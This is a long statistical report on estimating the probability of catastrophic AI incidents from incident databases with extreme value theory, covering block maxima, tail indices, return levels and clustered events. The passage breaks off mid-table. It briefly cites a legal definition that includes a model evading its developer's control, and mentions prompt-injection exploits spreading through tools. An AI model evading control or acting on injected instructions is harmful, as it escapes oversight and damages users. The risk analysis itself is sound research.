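# Estimating the risk of catastrophic AI harm from incident records: block maxima, tail indices and clustered events

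## The question and the terms it needs

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a set of observations, such as the highest flood of the year or the costliest fire in an insurer's books. It is mainly used to extrapolate beyond the largest value observed. For example, an engineer with sixty years of river levels may need to know how high a flood to expect once in a thousand years, and the theory supplies a family of curves for estimating this. The classical approach, the block-maxima method, divides the record into blocks of equal length, usually years, takes the largest value from each, and fits one of these curves to those maxima.

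Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged three public databases and counted 9,001 AI incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Most recorded incidents are small, and many occur in clusters, as when one flawed model or new fraud technique harms many people within a few weeks. Can we use this record to estimate how likely a catastrophic incident is?

Nobody appears to have published a block-maxima fit to the severities of AI incidents. The closest work is a power-law fit in *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset that groups 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents. The number of reports per incident has a heavy tail, with a fitted exponent of about 2.53. But report counts measure press attention, and a chatbot that insults a celebrity can easily get more coverage than a fatal error in a hospital. Any answer therefore has to draw on related evidence, which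 requires defining some terms.

### Incidents and their severity

Allmendinger and colleagues define an AI incident as an event in which harm results directly or indirectly from an AI system. They take this definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states that runs one of the three databases. The AI Incident Database, a public archive built from outside reports, uses a broader definition. In their *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) also include alleged harm and near harm, such as a voice-cloning scam that a bank employee stops just before the victim transfers the money. In aviation, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident only raises the risk of an accident, according to the database's page *Defining an "AI Incident"*. AI databases can record both as "incidents", which makes severity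 harder to study because a near miss has no loss to include in the calculation.

Severity is the size of the harm from one incident. It can be measured in natural units (deaths, money, people affected) or given as a rating. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, for example, rates harms from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, treat these ratings as ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. This is an obstacle to using extreme value theory, which needs to compare an event with one ten times larger. That comparison is meaningful for deaths and dollars but not for ratings.

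### Heavy tails and the tail index

A distribution has a heavy tail when the chance of exceeding a severity x falls roughly as a power of x. For large x,

P(severity > x) ≈ C · x^(−α),

where C is a constant and α is the tail index. A smaller α means a heavier tail. The index translates directly into how fast large events thin out:

| Tail index α | An event 10 times larger is rarer by a factor of | An event 100 times larger is rarer by a factor of | Mean severity |
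|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 3 | 10 | infinite |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | infinite |
| 1.5 | about 32 | 1,000 | finite |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | finite |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | finite |

If deaths per incident followed an exponential distribution with a mean of one, which has a light tail, an incident with more than a hundred deaths would be about 10^39 times rarer than one with more than ten, and in practice would never happen. The choice between a heavy and a light tail therefore matters far more than small adjustments to either.

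The means in the table are infinite whenever α is 1 or less, because larger events don't become rare fast enough to offset their size. This can be seen by dividing severities into tenfold bands (1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on) and adding up each band's contribution to the mean. At α = 2, events in each band are ten times larger and a hundred times rarer than in the band before, so each band adds a tenth as much and the total converges to a finite value. At α = 1, they are ten times larger and ten times rarer, so every band adds the same amount and the total grows without limit. Below 1, the total also grows without limit, since each band adds more than the last.

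Real harm is limited because the world has finite people and property. In practice, an α of 1 or less means that the average of past incidents is a poor guide to future ones. The largest event so far dominates that average, which jumps whenever a larger event occurs.

Much of the literature uses the shape parameter ξ (xi), which for a heavy tail equals 1/α, so an α of 2 is a ξ of 0.5. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) gives ξ below 1 as the condition for a finite average loss in the tail, which is the same as α above 1. ξ also covers tails that have no α. In *Treatment Effects in Extreme Regimes* (2023), a positive ξ marks a heavy tail, zero a tail that decays exponentially, and a negative value a tail with a hard upper limit. The names of the two parameters vary between fields. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) calls ξ the tail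 index and α the shape parameter, the reverse of the usage here, so a reader comparing estimates from two papers needs to check whether a larger number means a heavier or a lighter tail.

### Blocks, clusters and change over time

A block maximum is the largest severity within one block of consecutive time or events. *Derivatives of Risk Measures* (2024) writes the maximum of n losses as M_n = max(L_1, …, L_n). If the losses are independent and come from one distribution, and if their rescaled maxima settle into a stable pattern as n grows, that pattern is a generalized extreme value distribution. Its shape parameter is the ξ of the individual losses, so a curve fitted to a few maxima can carry information about the whole tail.

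The same paper mentions a rival method that keeps every value above a high threshold, and notes that most people consider it more useful in practice because it uses more of the extreme data. Block maxima have one advantage when the record is incomplete: the method needs only the largest event in each block, so it hardly matters how many minor incidents went unreported.

Results are usually reported as return levels. The return level for T blocks is the severity that a block maximum exceeds with probability 1/T. With yearly blocks, the worst event in any given year has a 1% chance of exceeding the 100-year return level. The name misleads people into expecting such events at regular intervals. If years are independent, the chance of ten years without such an event is about 90% (0.99¹⁰). For a 1,000-year event, it is about 99%. A decade without an event is therefore likely in both cases and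 provides very little evidence for distinguishing between them.

That calculation assumed independence. The assumption fails when extreme events cluster, meaning that they arrive in groups, typically because they share a cause. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which analyses the costs of AI subscriptions as an insurer would, describes two ways this can happen. A decline in a model's quality can raise costs for every user at once, and an exploit based on prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) can spread through connected tools. Ten losses from one exploit provide much less information about the tail than ten unrelated losses. Statisticians measure clustering with the extremal index, a number between 0 and 1 that is roughly one over the average number of extreme events in a cluster. According to the paper, no loss history for AI catastrophes is dense enough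 to estimate this kind of dependence directly, and the only way to calibrate it is to use analogues such as cloud outages.

A process is stationary when its statistical behaviour does not change over time. Ordinary block-maxima fits assume this, since they treat ten yearly maxima as ten draws from the same distribution. The assumption looks doubtful for AI, if only because exposure has grown. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur, and notes that general-purpose AI systems have reached billions of users since ChatGPT's launch in 2022. A year after that launch therefore covers far more AI use than a year before it.

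### What counts as catastrophic

"Catastrophic" needs a fixed meaning, or the probability of a catastrophe will depend on who is using the word. Senate Bill 53, a law on the developers of the most advanced AI models that California enacted in September 2025, provides a usable definition. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident (*California SB 53*, 2025, reproduced by the legal archive AGORA). For comparison, Giudici and colleagues analysed 1,498 incidents from the MIT tracker, of which 1,166 are rated 1 for direct financial harm and only 10 are rated 5.

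The law sets a test of conduct as well as a test of size. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Only the size test sets a threshold on a severity scale, so in this report an incident is catastrophic if it passes either of the two figures, whatever the system did.

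Incident records already contain events that meet that standard. The OECD monitor's entry *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020) counts the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner as one AI incident with 346 deaths, because the aircraft's flight-control software made automated decisions from sensor data. The AI Incident Database also has an entry for this software, and one of its attached reports, The Seattle Times' *Pilots struggled against Boeing's 737 MAX control system* (2018), covers only the first crash, which killed 189 people. An editor who treats the two crashes as one incident can nearly double the largest severity in such a record. More recently, the OECD monitor listed an AI-enabled targeting error by the US military that reportedly killed over 160 civilians in Iran.

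A few cases like these strongly affect the estimate, because the share of incidents beyond the legal line depends so much on α. Suppose that one incident in a hundred (an invented figure) kills at least one person, and that the number of deaths follows a power law from there upwards. With α = 1, about one incident in 5,000 kills more than 50 people, and a record of 9,000 incidents should contain one or two of them. With α = 2, the share is one in 250,000, and the same record would have less than a 4% chance of containing any. If a decade of data is not enough to distinguish an α of 1 from an α of 2, the estimated share is uncertain by a factor of fifty.

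### Frequency, severity and whether the process stays the same

Safety engineers define risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, carry that definition over to AI. The combination is convenient, but it makes it easy to run together how often incidents happen, how severe they are given that they happen, and whether future incidents will come from the same process as past ones. A simple product keeps frequency and severity apart:

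expected catastrophic incidents per year = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × chance that an incident is catastrophic.

When the result is small, it is also roughly the probability of at least one catastrophe in the year.

Frequency is the middle factor, and raw counts do not measure it. As Mengesha and colleagues argue, a count mixes the rate of harm per use with the amount of use and with people's readiness to notice and report harm. These can be partly separated for self-driving cars, because companies testing them in California must report the miles they drive. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the monthly count of self-driving incidents rose slightly between 2014 and 2025, while incidents per million miles, available only for late 2020 to late 2024, fell slightly. Neither trend was statistically distinguishable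 from no change, but the difference in direction illustrates how incident counts can rise because cars are driven more, even if the rate per mile does not.

The severity of incidents can change independently of their frequency. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, suggests that incidents per unit of use are falling while the largest losses from single incidents are rising, as people give AI systems more consequential work. Abraham and colleagues found a weaker sign of the same pattern in self-driving incidents. The trend in incident counts was flat, but when they weighted each incident by its severity rating, the trend rose, falling just short of conventional statistical significance. This is weak evidence because 96% of their 75 incidents were rated negligible or minor, and none was rated "severe" even though the record includes known fatal crashes.

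A block maximum depends on both the number of incidents and their severity. With a heavy tail of index α, the typical maximum of n events grows as n^(1/α). If AI use and the number of incidents both rise tenfold while the distribution of severity stays the same, the worst incident of the year will typically be ten times larger at α = 1 and about three times larger at α = 2. Rising yearly maxima therefore do not prove that the tail is getting heavier.

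No formula can establish whether the process stays the same. The airliner's flight-control software and a language model that helps someone build a weapon may be in the same database, but the mechanisms behind their harms have almost nothing in common. Including the 737 MAX crashes would make the tail look much heavier, but leaving them out would discard some of the few events large enough to be informative. Either way, we would learn little about models evading human control if the recorded harms came about in other ways. Touzet and colleagues attribute the uncertainty about advanced AI partly to the lack of historical data and partly to how developers make these systems, by fitting billions of parameters to data with no complete blueprint of the internal logic. More years of incidents would ease the shortage of data but would help less with the missing blueprint, since each new generation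 of models may fail in ways that the previous one did not.

The evidence consists of theorems about maxima, simulations of short and clustered records, AI incident databases, controlled tests of AI models, structural models combined with expert judgement, and the longer records of wars, attacks, accidents and floods.

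## What theory says about block maxima of independent events

Suppose that a block holds m incidents whose severities are independent draws from one distribution, and write F(x) for the probability that a single severity is at most x. The largest of them, M_m, is at most x only when all m are, so

P(M_m ≤ x) = F(x)^m.

In practice we have to estimate F, and raising an estimate to a high power magnifies its errors. With 1,000 incidents in a block, the maximum has a 37% chance of staying below x if F(x) is 0.999, and a 61% chance if F(x) is 0.9995. Few records are long enough to tell those two values apart. The block-maxima method avoids this problem by modelling the maxima directly, which is possible because maxima from very different distributions end up following the same small family of curves.

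### The extremal types theorem

Belzile and Davison (2026), in *How long should a block be?*, give the theorem in its modern form. Suppose there are constants c_m > 0 and d_m such that the distribution of (M_m − d_m)/c_m settles down as m grows, and that the limit is not a single point. Then the limit must be a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution,

H(x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) },

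wherever the square bracket is positive. Here μ sets the location, σ > 0 sets the scale, and ξ is the shape parameter. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp{ −exp[ −(x − μ)/σ ] }. Fisher and Tippett had described three separate families in 1928. As Bücher and Segers (2016) recount in *On the maximum likelihood estimator for the Generalized Extreme-Value distribution*, von Mises and Jenkinson later joined them in one formula, so a modern fit doesn't have to assume one of the three beforehand.

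A line of algebra is enough for the simplest example of each family, using the fact that (1 − a/m)^m tends to e^(−a). Take first a pure power law, P(severity > x) = x^(−α) for x above 1, and divide the maximum by m^(1/α):

P(M_m ≤ m^(1/α) · x) = (1 − x^(−α)/m)^m → exp(−x^(−α)).

This is the Fréchet case, with ξ = 1/α > 0. The distribution has no upper limit, and its tail has the same exponent α as the tail of the individual incidents.

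For an exponential distribution with mean 1, subtracting log m does the same job:

P(M_m ≤ x + log m) = (1 − e^(−x)/m)^m → exp(−e^(−x)).

In the Gumbel case (ξ = 0), maxima still grow without limit, but only with the logarithm of the number of incidents. The normal distribution also falls in this case, as Lin, Kong and Azencott (2024) note in *Multi-Quantile Estimators for the Parameters of Generalized Extreme Value Distribution*.

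An example of the third family, the Weibull case with ξ < 0, is a severity spread evenly between 0 and 1. As the number of events m grows, the maximum approaches 1 and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/m, which corresponds to ξ = −1. Real harm also has an upper limit, so strictly speaking a positive ξ can only describe harms well below that limit.

The theorem does not guarantee that a limit exists, although Dombry and Ferreira (2017), in *Maximum likelihood estimators based on the block maxima method*, observe that one does for most common continuous distributions. The theorem also does not specify how long the blocks must be for the curve to be accurate, which causes most of the problems discussed later.

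### Max-stability and return levels

If we take the largest of r independent draws from a GEV distribution, the result is again GEV with the same ξ. Raising H to the power r only multiplies the exponent by r, and a change of location and scale absorbs that factor:

μ_r = μ + σ(r^ξ − 1)/ξ and σ_r = σ · r^ξ.

This property, max-stability, justifies extrapolation. The worst incident of a century is the largest of a hundred yearly maxima. If the yearly maxima follow a GEV distribution, the century's maximum follows the GEV distribution obtained by setting r = 100, so we can estimate it without a century of records. Many other curves would fit sixty yearly maxima just as well, but most of them change form for longer blocks, so a good fit to the yearly values would not justify using them to extrapolate.

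The return level for T blocks, z_T, is the value at which H equals 1 − 1/T. Solving for it gives the formula that Carl, Padoan and Rizzelli (2025) use in *Asymptotic theory for the likelihood-based block maxima method in time series*:

z_T = μ + (σ/ξ) · { [−log(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1 }.

For large T this is close to μ + (σ/ξ)(T^ξ − 1), or μ + σ log T when ξ = 0. The table shows values from the exact formula for four distributions with the same invented location (10) and scale (5).

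| Shape ξ | 10-block level | 100-block level | 1,000-block level | 10,000-block level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 19 | 25 | 29 | 31 |
| 0 | 21 | 33 | 45 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 100 | 316 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 52 | about 500 | about 5,000 | about 50,000 |

At ten blocks the four levels are within a factor of three of each other, but at 10,000 blocks the highest is about 1,600 times the lowest. A short record therefore offers little help in telling these distributions apart, even though they give very different levels for the rare events that matter most.

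In the heavy-tailed rows, the term T^ξ soon dominates as T grows, so a level 100 times rarer is about 100^ξ times larger. That is a factor of 10 when ξ = 0.5 and a factor of 100 when ξ = 1. This approximate ratio doesn't depend on location or scale, so nearly all the uncertainty in a long extrapolation comes from ξ. If the estimate of ξ is 0.2 too high, the extrapolated level is about two and a half times too large (100^0.2) over a 100-fold extrapolation and more than six times too large over a 10,000-fold one.

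### Estimating ξ, and the best error one can hope for

The usual way to fit the curve is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values under which the observed maxima would have been most probable. For heavy tails there is a version with only two parameters, the Fréchet distribution that starts at zero:

P(M ≤ x) = exp[ −(x/s)^(−1/ξ) ],

where s is a scale. Bücher and Segers (2015), in *Maximum likelihood estimation for the Fréchet distribution based on block maxima*, prove that its likelihood has exactly one peak unless all the observed maxima are equal, so the fit can't get stuck on the wrong one.

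The precision of this fit follows from taking logarithms. If Y = log M, then

P(Y ≤ y) = exp{ −exp[ −(y − log s)/ξ ] },

which is a Gumbel distribution with location log s and scale ξ. Estimating how heavy the tail is therefore amounts to estimating how spread out the logged maxima are. For a single Gumbel observation, the Fisher information (the standard measure of how precisely data can pin down parameters) is 1/ξ² times the matrix

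| | location | scale |
|---|---|---|
| **location** | 1 | −(1 − γ) |
| **scale** | −(1 − γ) | π²/6 + (1 − γ)² |

where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. The determinant of this matrix is π²/6. Inverting it gives a variance of 6ξ²/(π²k) for an estimate of ξ from k independent maxima, and so

standard error of ξ ≈ (√6/π) · ξ/√k ≈ 0.78ξ/√k.

Bücher and Segers give the equivalent result for the tail index, a variance of 6α²/(π²k). The number of incidents in each block doesn't appear in the formula. A year supplies one maximum whether it has fifty recorded incidents or a thousand. Estimating ξ with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 61 maxima, whatever that value is.

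The two-parameter formula gives the standard error in the best case, where the maxima are independent and exactly Fréchet and the distribution starts at zero. The full GEV fit also has to estimate the starting point, which makes its estimate of ξ less precise. For 1,000 maxima, Lin and colleagues calculated its standard errors as 0.025 at ξ = 0.2, 0.039 at ξ = 1 and 0.058 at ξ = 2, compared with 0.005, 0.025 and 0.049 from the two-parameter formula. At ξ = 0.5, the information matrix that Dombry and Ferreira reprint gives a standard error of about 0.97/√k for the full fit, against 0.39/√k in the best case. Fixing the starting point at zero is reasonable for losses, but at finite block lengths the best-fitting curve may start somewhere else, and then the extra precision comes with a bias.

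Even the theoretical errors can be too small. Lin and colleagues also simulated 1,000 samples of 1,000 maxima each. At ξ = 1, the full fit had an error of 0.040, almost exactly as predicted. At ξ = 2, the error was 0.729, more than ten times the prediction, presumably because the numerical search for the peak failed in some of the samples.

People used the full GEV fit for decades before key results about it were proved. The range of possible values in a GEV distribution depends on its parameters, so the standard proofs don't apply. Bücher and Segers first proved in their 2016 paper that the estimates are approximately normal in large samples when ξ > −1/2, a result that others had long treated as settled. Carl and colleagues then showed that the estimate is consistent and unique when the search covers the full range of parameters. Heavy tails satisfy ξ > −1/2, but these results are for large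 numbers of maxima and guarantee very little for ten or twenty.

### Choosing the block length

Long blocks bring the maxima closer to a true GEV distribution but leave fewer of them. Short blocks supply plenty of maxima, to which the curve may be a poor fit. Belzile and Davison put a price on the first mistake. They suppose that the data already follow a GEV distribution exactly and work out how much precision survives if we keep only the largest of every m values. Their overall measure, which combines all three parameters, falls as

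1 / m^(1 + 2ξ/3).

Using yearly maxima instead of monthly ones (m = 12) when monthly maxima would have been adequate reduces efficiency to about 8% at ξ = 0, 3.6% at ξ = 0.5 and 1.6% at ξ = 1. The loss is greater for heavy tails because the second, third and fourth largest values also contain a good deal of information about the tail, and longer blocks discard them.

These percentages overstate the loss for an analyst who only wants to estimate high levels. Much of the loss is in estimating the location and scale of the original monthly distribution, which the analyst would have to do by extrapolating down from the yearly maxima. The confidence interval for ξ becomes √12, or about 3.5, times as long. For the level that one monthly value in 20 exceeds, using only the maxima loses fairly little precision, because the interval from the full data is still between 70% and 80% as long as the one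 from the maxima alone.

Belzile and Davison propose a likelihood-ratio test of max-stability to detect the opposite mistake, using blocks that are too short. The test groups maxima from short blocks (in pairs, say) and compares the largest value in each group with the distribution that max-stability implies. The simplest version adds one parameter, a factor by which the effective block length may differ from its nominal value. A second version allows the location and scale of the largest values to vary, and a third allows the shape to vary too. In simulations from GEV models, the one-parameter version was the best at detecting departures, even when the departure was not a change in effective block length, and it had high power with as few as 25 pairs. They recommend starting with the shortest sensible block and lengthening it until the test no longer rejects max-stability.

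Their main example uses 921 daily maximum wind gusts from the Cheeseboro weather station in Southern California, covering 1 January to 1 February in the years 1996 to 2026. The strongest gust was 92 miles per hour. A GEV curve fitted to the daily values puts the 50-year maximum far above that, while fits to blocks of four days or more give lower estimates that roughly agree with one another. The test rejects one-day blocks outright and two-day blocks with p-values of 0.047 or less when they are compared with blocks twice as long. For four-day blocks, the three versions of the test give p-values of 0.38, 0.55 and 0.16, so there is no evidence against them. From the four-day maxima, Belzile and Davison estimate a median 50-year gust of 86.7 mph, with a 95% interval from 83.1 to 105.1. The interval extends about five times as far above the estimate as below it. This asymmetry is typical of return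 levels, because the data constrain how light the tail can be much better than how heavy.

Another of their examples is closer to the problem of rare disasters. The Abisko research station in northern Sweden has rainfall records for 1913 to 2014, and earlier research suggests that more than 69.9 mm of rain in three days can trigger landslides there. Weekly blocks failed the test and 28-day blocks passed. The fitted probability of exceeding the threshold in a given summer was 0.93%, with a 95% interval from 0.16% to 3.1%. The annual probability was therefore still uncertain by a factor of about twenty after a century of measurements that included one episode above the threshold.

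### Block maxima or threshold exceedances

The rival method, which keeps every value above a high threshold t, rests on a companion theorem. The excesses approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution,

P(severity > t + x, given severity > t) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ_t)^(−1/ξ),

with the same ξ as the block maxima and a scale σ_t that depends on the threshold. Its reputation for efficiency comes from cases like this: if the two worst incidents of a decade happen in the same year, the yearly maximum discards one of them.

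*A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach* (Bücher and Zhou, 2018) shows that the better method depends on how severities are distributed. If individual severities follow a Fréchet distribution exactly, then even the maxima of blocks of length one follow a GEV distribution. Every observation is therefore usable, and the error in ξ falls as 1/√n in the number of incidents n, a rate the threshold method can't match. If severities follow a pure Pareto distribution, the threshold method achieves this rate and the block maxima method can't.

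Real data are somewhere in between, and the outcome depends on how quickly the approximation improves. Suppose its bias shrinks as m^ρ, where m is the block length and ρ is negative, or in the same way as the threshold rises. Longer blocks or higher thresholds reduce the bias but leave fewer data. With the best compromise, the error falls as n^(ρ/(1 − 2ρ)), where n is the number of incidents. If ρ = −1, this is n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many incidents. Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail with α = 4, has ρ = −0.5 under both methods, so halving the error takes sixteen times as many.

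When the two methods have the same rate, the comparison depends on bias and variance. For ξ between −0.5 and 0.5 and equal numbers of data points, block maxima have the smaller variance and threshold exceedances the smaller bias. Dombry and Ferreira found that, under maximum likelihood, the threshold method performs better overall when each method uses its own best number of data points. With probability-weighted moments, another fitting technique, block maxima mostly perform better. Bücher and Zhou conclude that neither method is better overall.

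That conclusion seems right about the theory, but analysts rarely have a free choice of method. Sometimes only the maxima survive, as with many old river records. Clustered incidents also affect the two methods differently, and both methods rely on a limit that the data may not have reached.

### A lognormal that looks like a power law

*Metastatistics of Extreme Values and its Application in Hydrology* (2012) reports that maxima of exponential variables converge to the GEV distribution extremely fast, but warns that a million observations per block may not be enough for other members of the Weibull family, which hydrologists use for daily rainfall. In Bücher and Zhou's list of examples, the Weibull, gamma and normal distributions all have ρ = 0, so the bias shrinks more slowly than any power of the block length.

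Even when convergence is slow, some GEV curve often fits the maxima very well at a finite block length, but its shape differs from the limiting one. Statisticians call this the penultimate approximation. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) explains that maximum likelihood estimates tend to be closer to the penultimate shape than to the limiting one, and that the penultimate shape changes as the blocks lengthen. The error can go in either direction. *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* (2019) recounts that maxima of normal variables have the limit ξ = 0, but a curve with negative ξ fits them better at finite block lengths. An analyst who took that fit literally would conclude that severity has an upper limit when it has none.

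For harm data the lognormal distribution is the more worrying case. A severity is lognormal when its logarithm is normal, as tends to happen when many independent factors multiply together. Its tail eventually falls faster than any power of x, so it has no tail index at all, and its maxima have a Gumbel limit. It is one of the worked examples in *Gumbel and Fréchet convergence of the maxima of independent random walks* (2019). Belzile and Davison give a formula for the penultimate shape. With f the density of a single severity, let

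φ(x) = −F(x) · log F(x) / f(x).

The apparent ξ at block length m is the slope of φ at the level where −log F = 1/m. The table shows the apparent ξ for a lognormal whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, so an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the harm by about seven.

| Incidents per block | Apparent ξ | Apparent tail index α |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 2.0 |
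| 10,000 | 0.44 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.36 | 2.7 |
| Limit | 0 | none |

At any block length an analyst is likely to use, this distribution looks like a power law with a fairly heavy tail. An analyst with 1,000 incidents per block would report an α of about 2 and see nothing in the fit to cast doubt on it.

The wrong tail is a usable guide to events somewhat larger than those on record, but it gets worse the further we extrapolate. Suppose we ignore sampling error and use max-stability to extend the ideal GEV curve for blocks of 1,000 incidents to longer blocks. For a block 100 times longer, the typical maximum comes out only about 15% too high. For a block 10,000 times longer, it is about 90% too high, and the curve overstates the probability of an incident above that level by a factor of roughly six.

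In principle, the drift in the table would distinguish the lognormal from a true power law, for which ξ settles on one value. In practice, the drift is hard to detect because the apparent ξ falls by only 0.11 between blocks of 100 and blocks of 1,000. A full GEV fit needs nearly 400 maxima to reduce the standard error at the longer block length to 0.05. That requires nearly 400,000 independent incidents from an unchanging process, more than forty times as many as the merged databases contain.

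## What theory says when events come in clusters

The previous section assumed independent incidents, but most of the theory also holds when incidents cluster. Block maxima still approach a GEV distribution with the same ξ, provided that the dependence between incidents fades quickly enough as they get further apart. One extra parameter, the extremal index θ, measures the effect of clustering on the maxima.

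### Leadbetter's condition and the extremal index

The usual requirement on dependence, from the statistician M. R. Leadbetter, concerns stretches of the record separated by a long gap. Knowing whether one stretch contains a severity above some very high threshold must give almost no information about whether another does. The condition applies only to extreme values, so minor incidents can stay correlated for years. It also allows any amount of dependence within a stretch. *Extremes and Recurrence in Dynamical Systems* (2016) describes a companion condition that rules out clusters of extremes. When both conditions hold, the maxima behave just as they would for independent events. This section deals with the case where only Leadbetter's condition holds.

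To define θ, choose a threshold u that n incidents exceed τ times on average. If the incidents are independent, the chance that none of them exceeds u is about e^(−τ). If they cluster, the chance is

P(M_n ≤ u) ≈ e^(−θτ) ≈ F(u)^(θn),

and the θ that makes this true for every τ is the extremal index. With an average of one exceedance (τ = 1), independent incidents leave the record free of exceedances 37% of the time. With θ = 1/3, the figure is 72%. The average number of exceedances is the same, but they arrive in groups, so more periods have none at all.

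Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some variations on the extremal index*, explain why 1/θ is the average cluster size. Cut the record into blocks and treat all the exceedances within one block as a cluster. The average number of exceedances in a block that has at least one is then

r · P(X > u) / P(M_r > u),

where r is the block length, and as the threshold rises this ratio tends to 1/θ. Alternatively, θ is the chance that no further exceedance follows soon after a given one. Only the last member of each cluster has that property, so in clusters of five it holds for one exceedance in five. *On limiting cluster size distributions for processes of exceedances for stationary sequences* (2010) mentions a counterexample to this reading of θ but confirms that it holds under broad assumptions.

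A moving maximum is the simplest case. Let each X be the largest of three consecutive independent values, X_t = max(Z_t, Z_(t+1), Z_(t+2)). One huge Z then shows up in three successive X's. The largest of n X's is the largest of n + 2 Z's, while a single X stays below u only if three Z's do, so

P(M_n ≤ u) = F_Z(u)^(n+2) = F_X(u)^((n+2)/3),

which gives θ = 1/3.

The extremal index θ does not measure correlation in general. Suppose each value in a series is φ times the previous one plus a new shock, X_t = φX_(t−1) + Z_t, with φ between 0 and 1. If the shocks are normal, θ is 1 even for φ = 0.9, so despite the strong correlation, values above a threshold tend to occur singly as the threshold rises. If the shocks have a power-law tail with index α, Buriticá and colleagues give θ = 1 − φ^α. After one huge shock, another is unlikely to follow at once, so the next value is about φ times as large.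 It is therefore above a high threshold u only if the current value is above u/φ, which happens with probability φ^α when the current value is above u.

With φ = 0.9, the average cluster has about three events at α = 4, seven at α = 1.5 and ten at α = 1. Heavier tails (smaller α) produce larger clusters because a single shock can be so large that its after-effects are still extreme.

### What clustering does to the fitted curve

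The formula F(u)^(θm) means that the largest of m clustered incidents behaves like the largest of θm independent ones. We already know how a GEV distribution responds to a change in the number of events. Putting θ in place of r in the max-stability formulas gives

μ_θ = μ + σ(θ^ξ − 1)/ξ and σ_θ = σ · θ^ξ.

Clustering lowers the location and the scale but doesn't change ξ. If clusters have four members on average, the scale falls to a half at ξ = 0.5 and to a quarter at ξ = 1. An analyst who fits the curve directly to the maxima doesn't need to correct for this, because the fitted location and scale already include the effect. According to *Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications* (2020), θ attracts interest partly because clustering doesn't change the type of limit.

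Clustering slows convergence because it shortens the effective block. In the earlier lognormal example, blocks of 1,000 independent incidents gave an apparent ξ of 0.51, although the true limit is zero. If the same incidents came in clusters of ten, each block would behave like one of 100 independent incidents, and the apparent ξ would be about 0.62. An analyst who chooses the block length by counting incidents rather than separate causes will therefore overestimate how close the maxima are to their limit.

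### A clustered process worked through

One process appears throughout this literature because its extremal index is easy to derive:

X(n) = max( φX(n−1), (1−φ)Z(n) ).

Here φ is between 0 and 1, and the Z(n) are independent draws from the standard Fréchet distribution, P(Z ≤ x) = exp(−1/x), which has α = 1. Each value is the larger of a new shock and φ times the previous value. With φ = 0.9, a value of 1,000 is followed by values of at least 900, 810 and 729.

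We first need the distribution of a single X. Substituting the definition into itself again and again gives X(n) as the largest of (1−φ)Z(n), φ(1−φ)Z(n−1), φ²(1−φ)Z(n−2) and so on. X(n) is at most x only if all of these are, and so

P(X ≤ x) = exp{ −(1−φ)(1 + φ + φ² + …)/x } = exp(−1/x),

because the series in the brackets sums to 1/(1−φ). A single X therefore has the same distribution as a single Z, whatever φ is, and φ controls only the clustering.

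Now take a block of m values. If X(1) is at most x, a later value can exceed x only through a fresh shock, since shrinking a value never makes it larger. Bücher and Segers (2018), in *Inference for heavy tailed stationary time series based on sliding blocks*, use this to split the probability into independent parts:

P(M_m ≤ x) = P(X(1) ≤ x) · P( (1−φ)Z ≤ x )^(m−1) = exp{ −[1 + (m−1)(1−φ)]/x }.

For m independent values, the square bracket would be m. The ratio of the bracket to m tends to 1 − φ as the block gets longer, so θ = 1 − φ. With φ = 0.9, the maximum of a block of 100 values has the same distribution as the maximum of 10.9 independent values. For shocks with a different tail index α, the same steps give θ = 1 − φ^α, as in the additive series above.

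### The max-spectrum

Stoev and Michailidis (2009), in *On the Estimation of the Heavy–Tail Exponent in Time Series*, estimate the tail index from the rate at which maxima grow as blocks get longer. With a heavy tail, the typical maximum of m values grows as m^ξ, so each doubling of the block adds ξ to its base-2 logarithm. The method takes three steps:

1. Cut the series into consecutive blocks of 2^j values, for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and take the maximum of each block. The number j is the scale.
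2. At each scale, average the base-2 logarithms of the maxima. Call the average Y_j.
3. Fit a straight line to Y_j against j. Its slope estimates ξ, and one over the slope estimates α.

The max-spectrum is the plot of Y_j against j. We can illustrate it with the invented series 1, 2, 1, 8, 4, 1, 2, 1, 1, 16, 2, 4, 1, 2, 1, 1.

| Scale j | Block length | Block maxima | Their base-2 logarithms | Average Y_j |
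|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2, 8, 4, 2, 16, 4, 2, 1 | 1, 3, 2, 1, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 1.75 |
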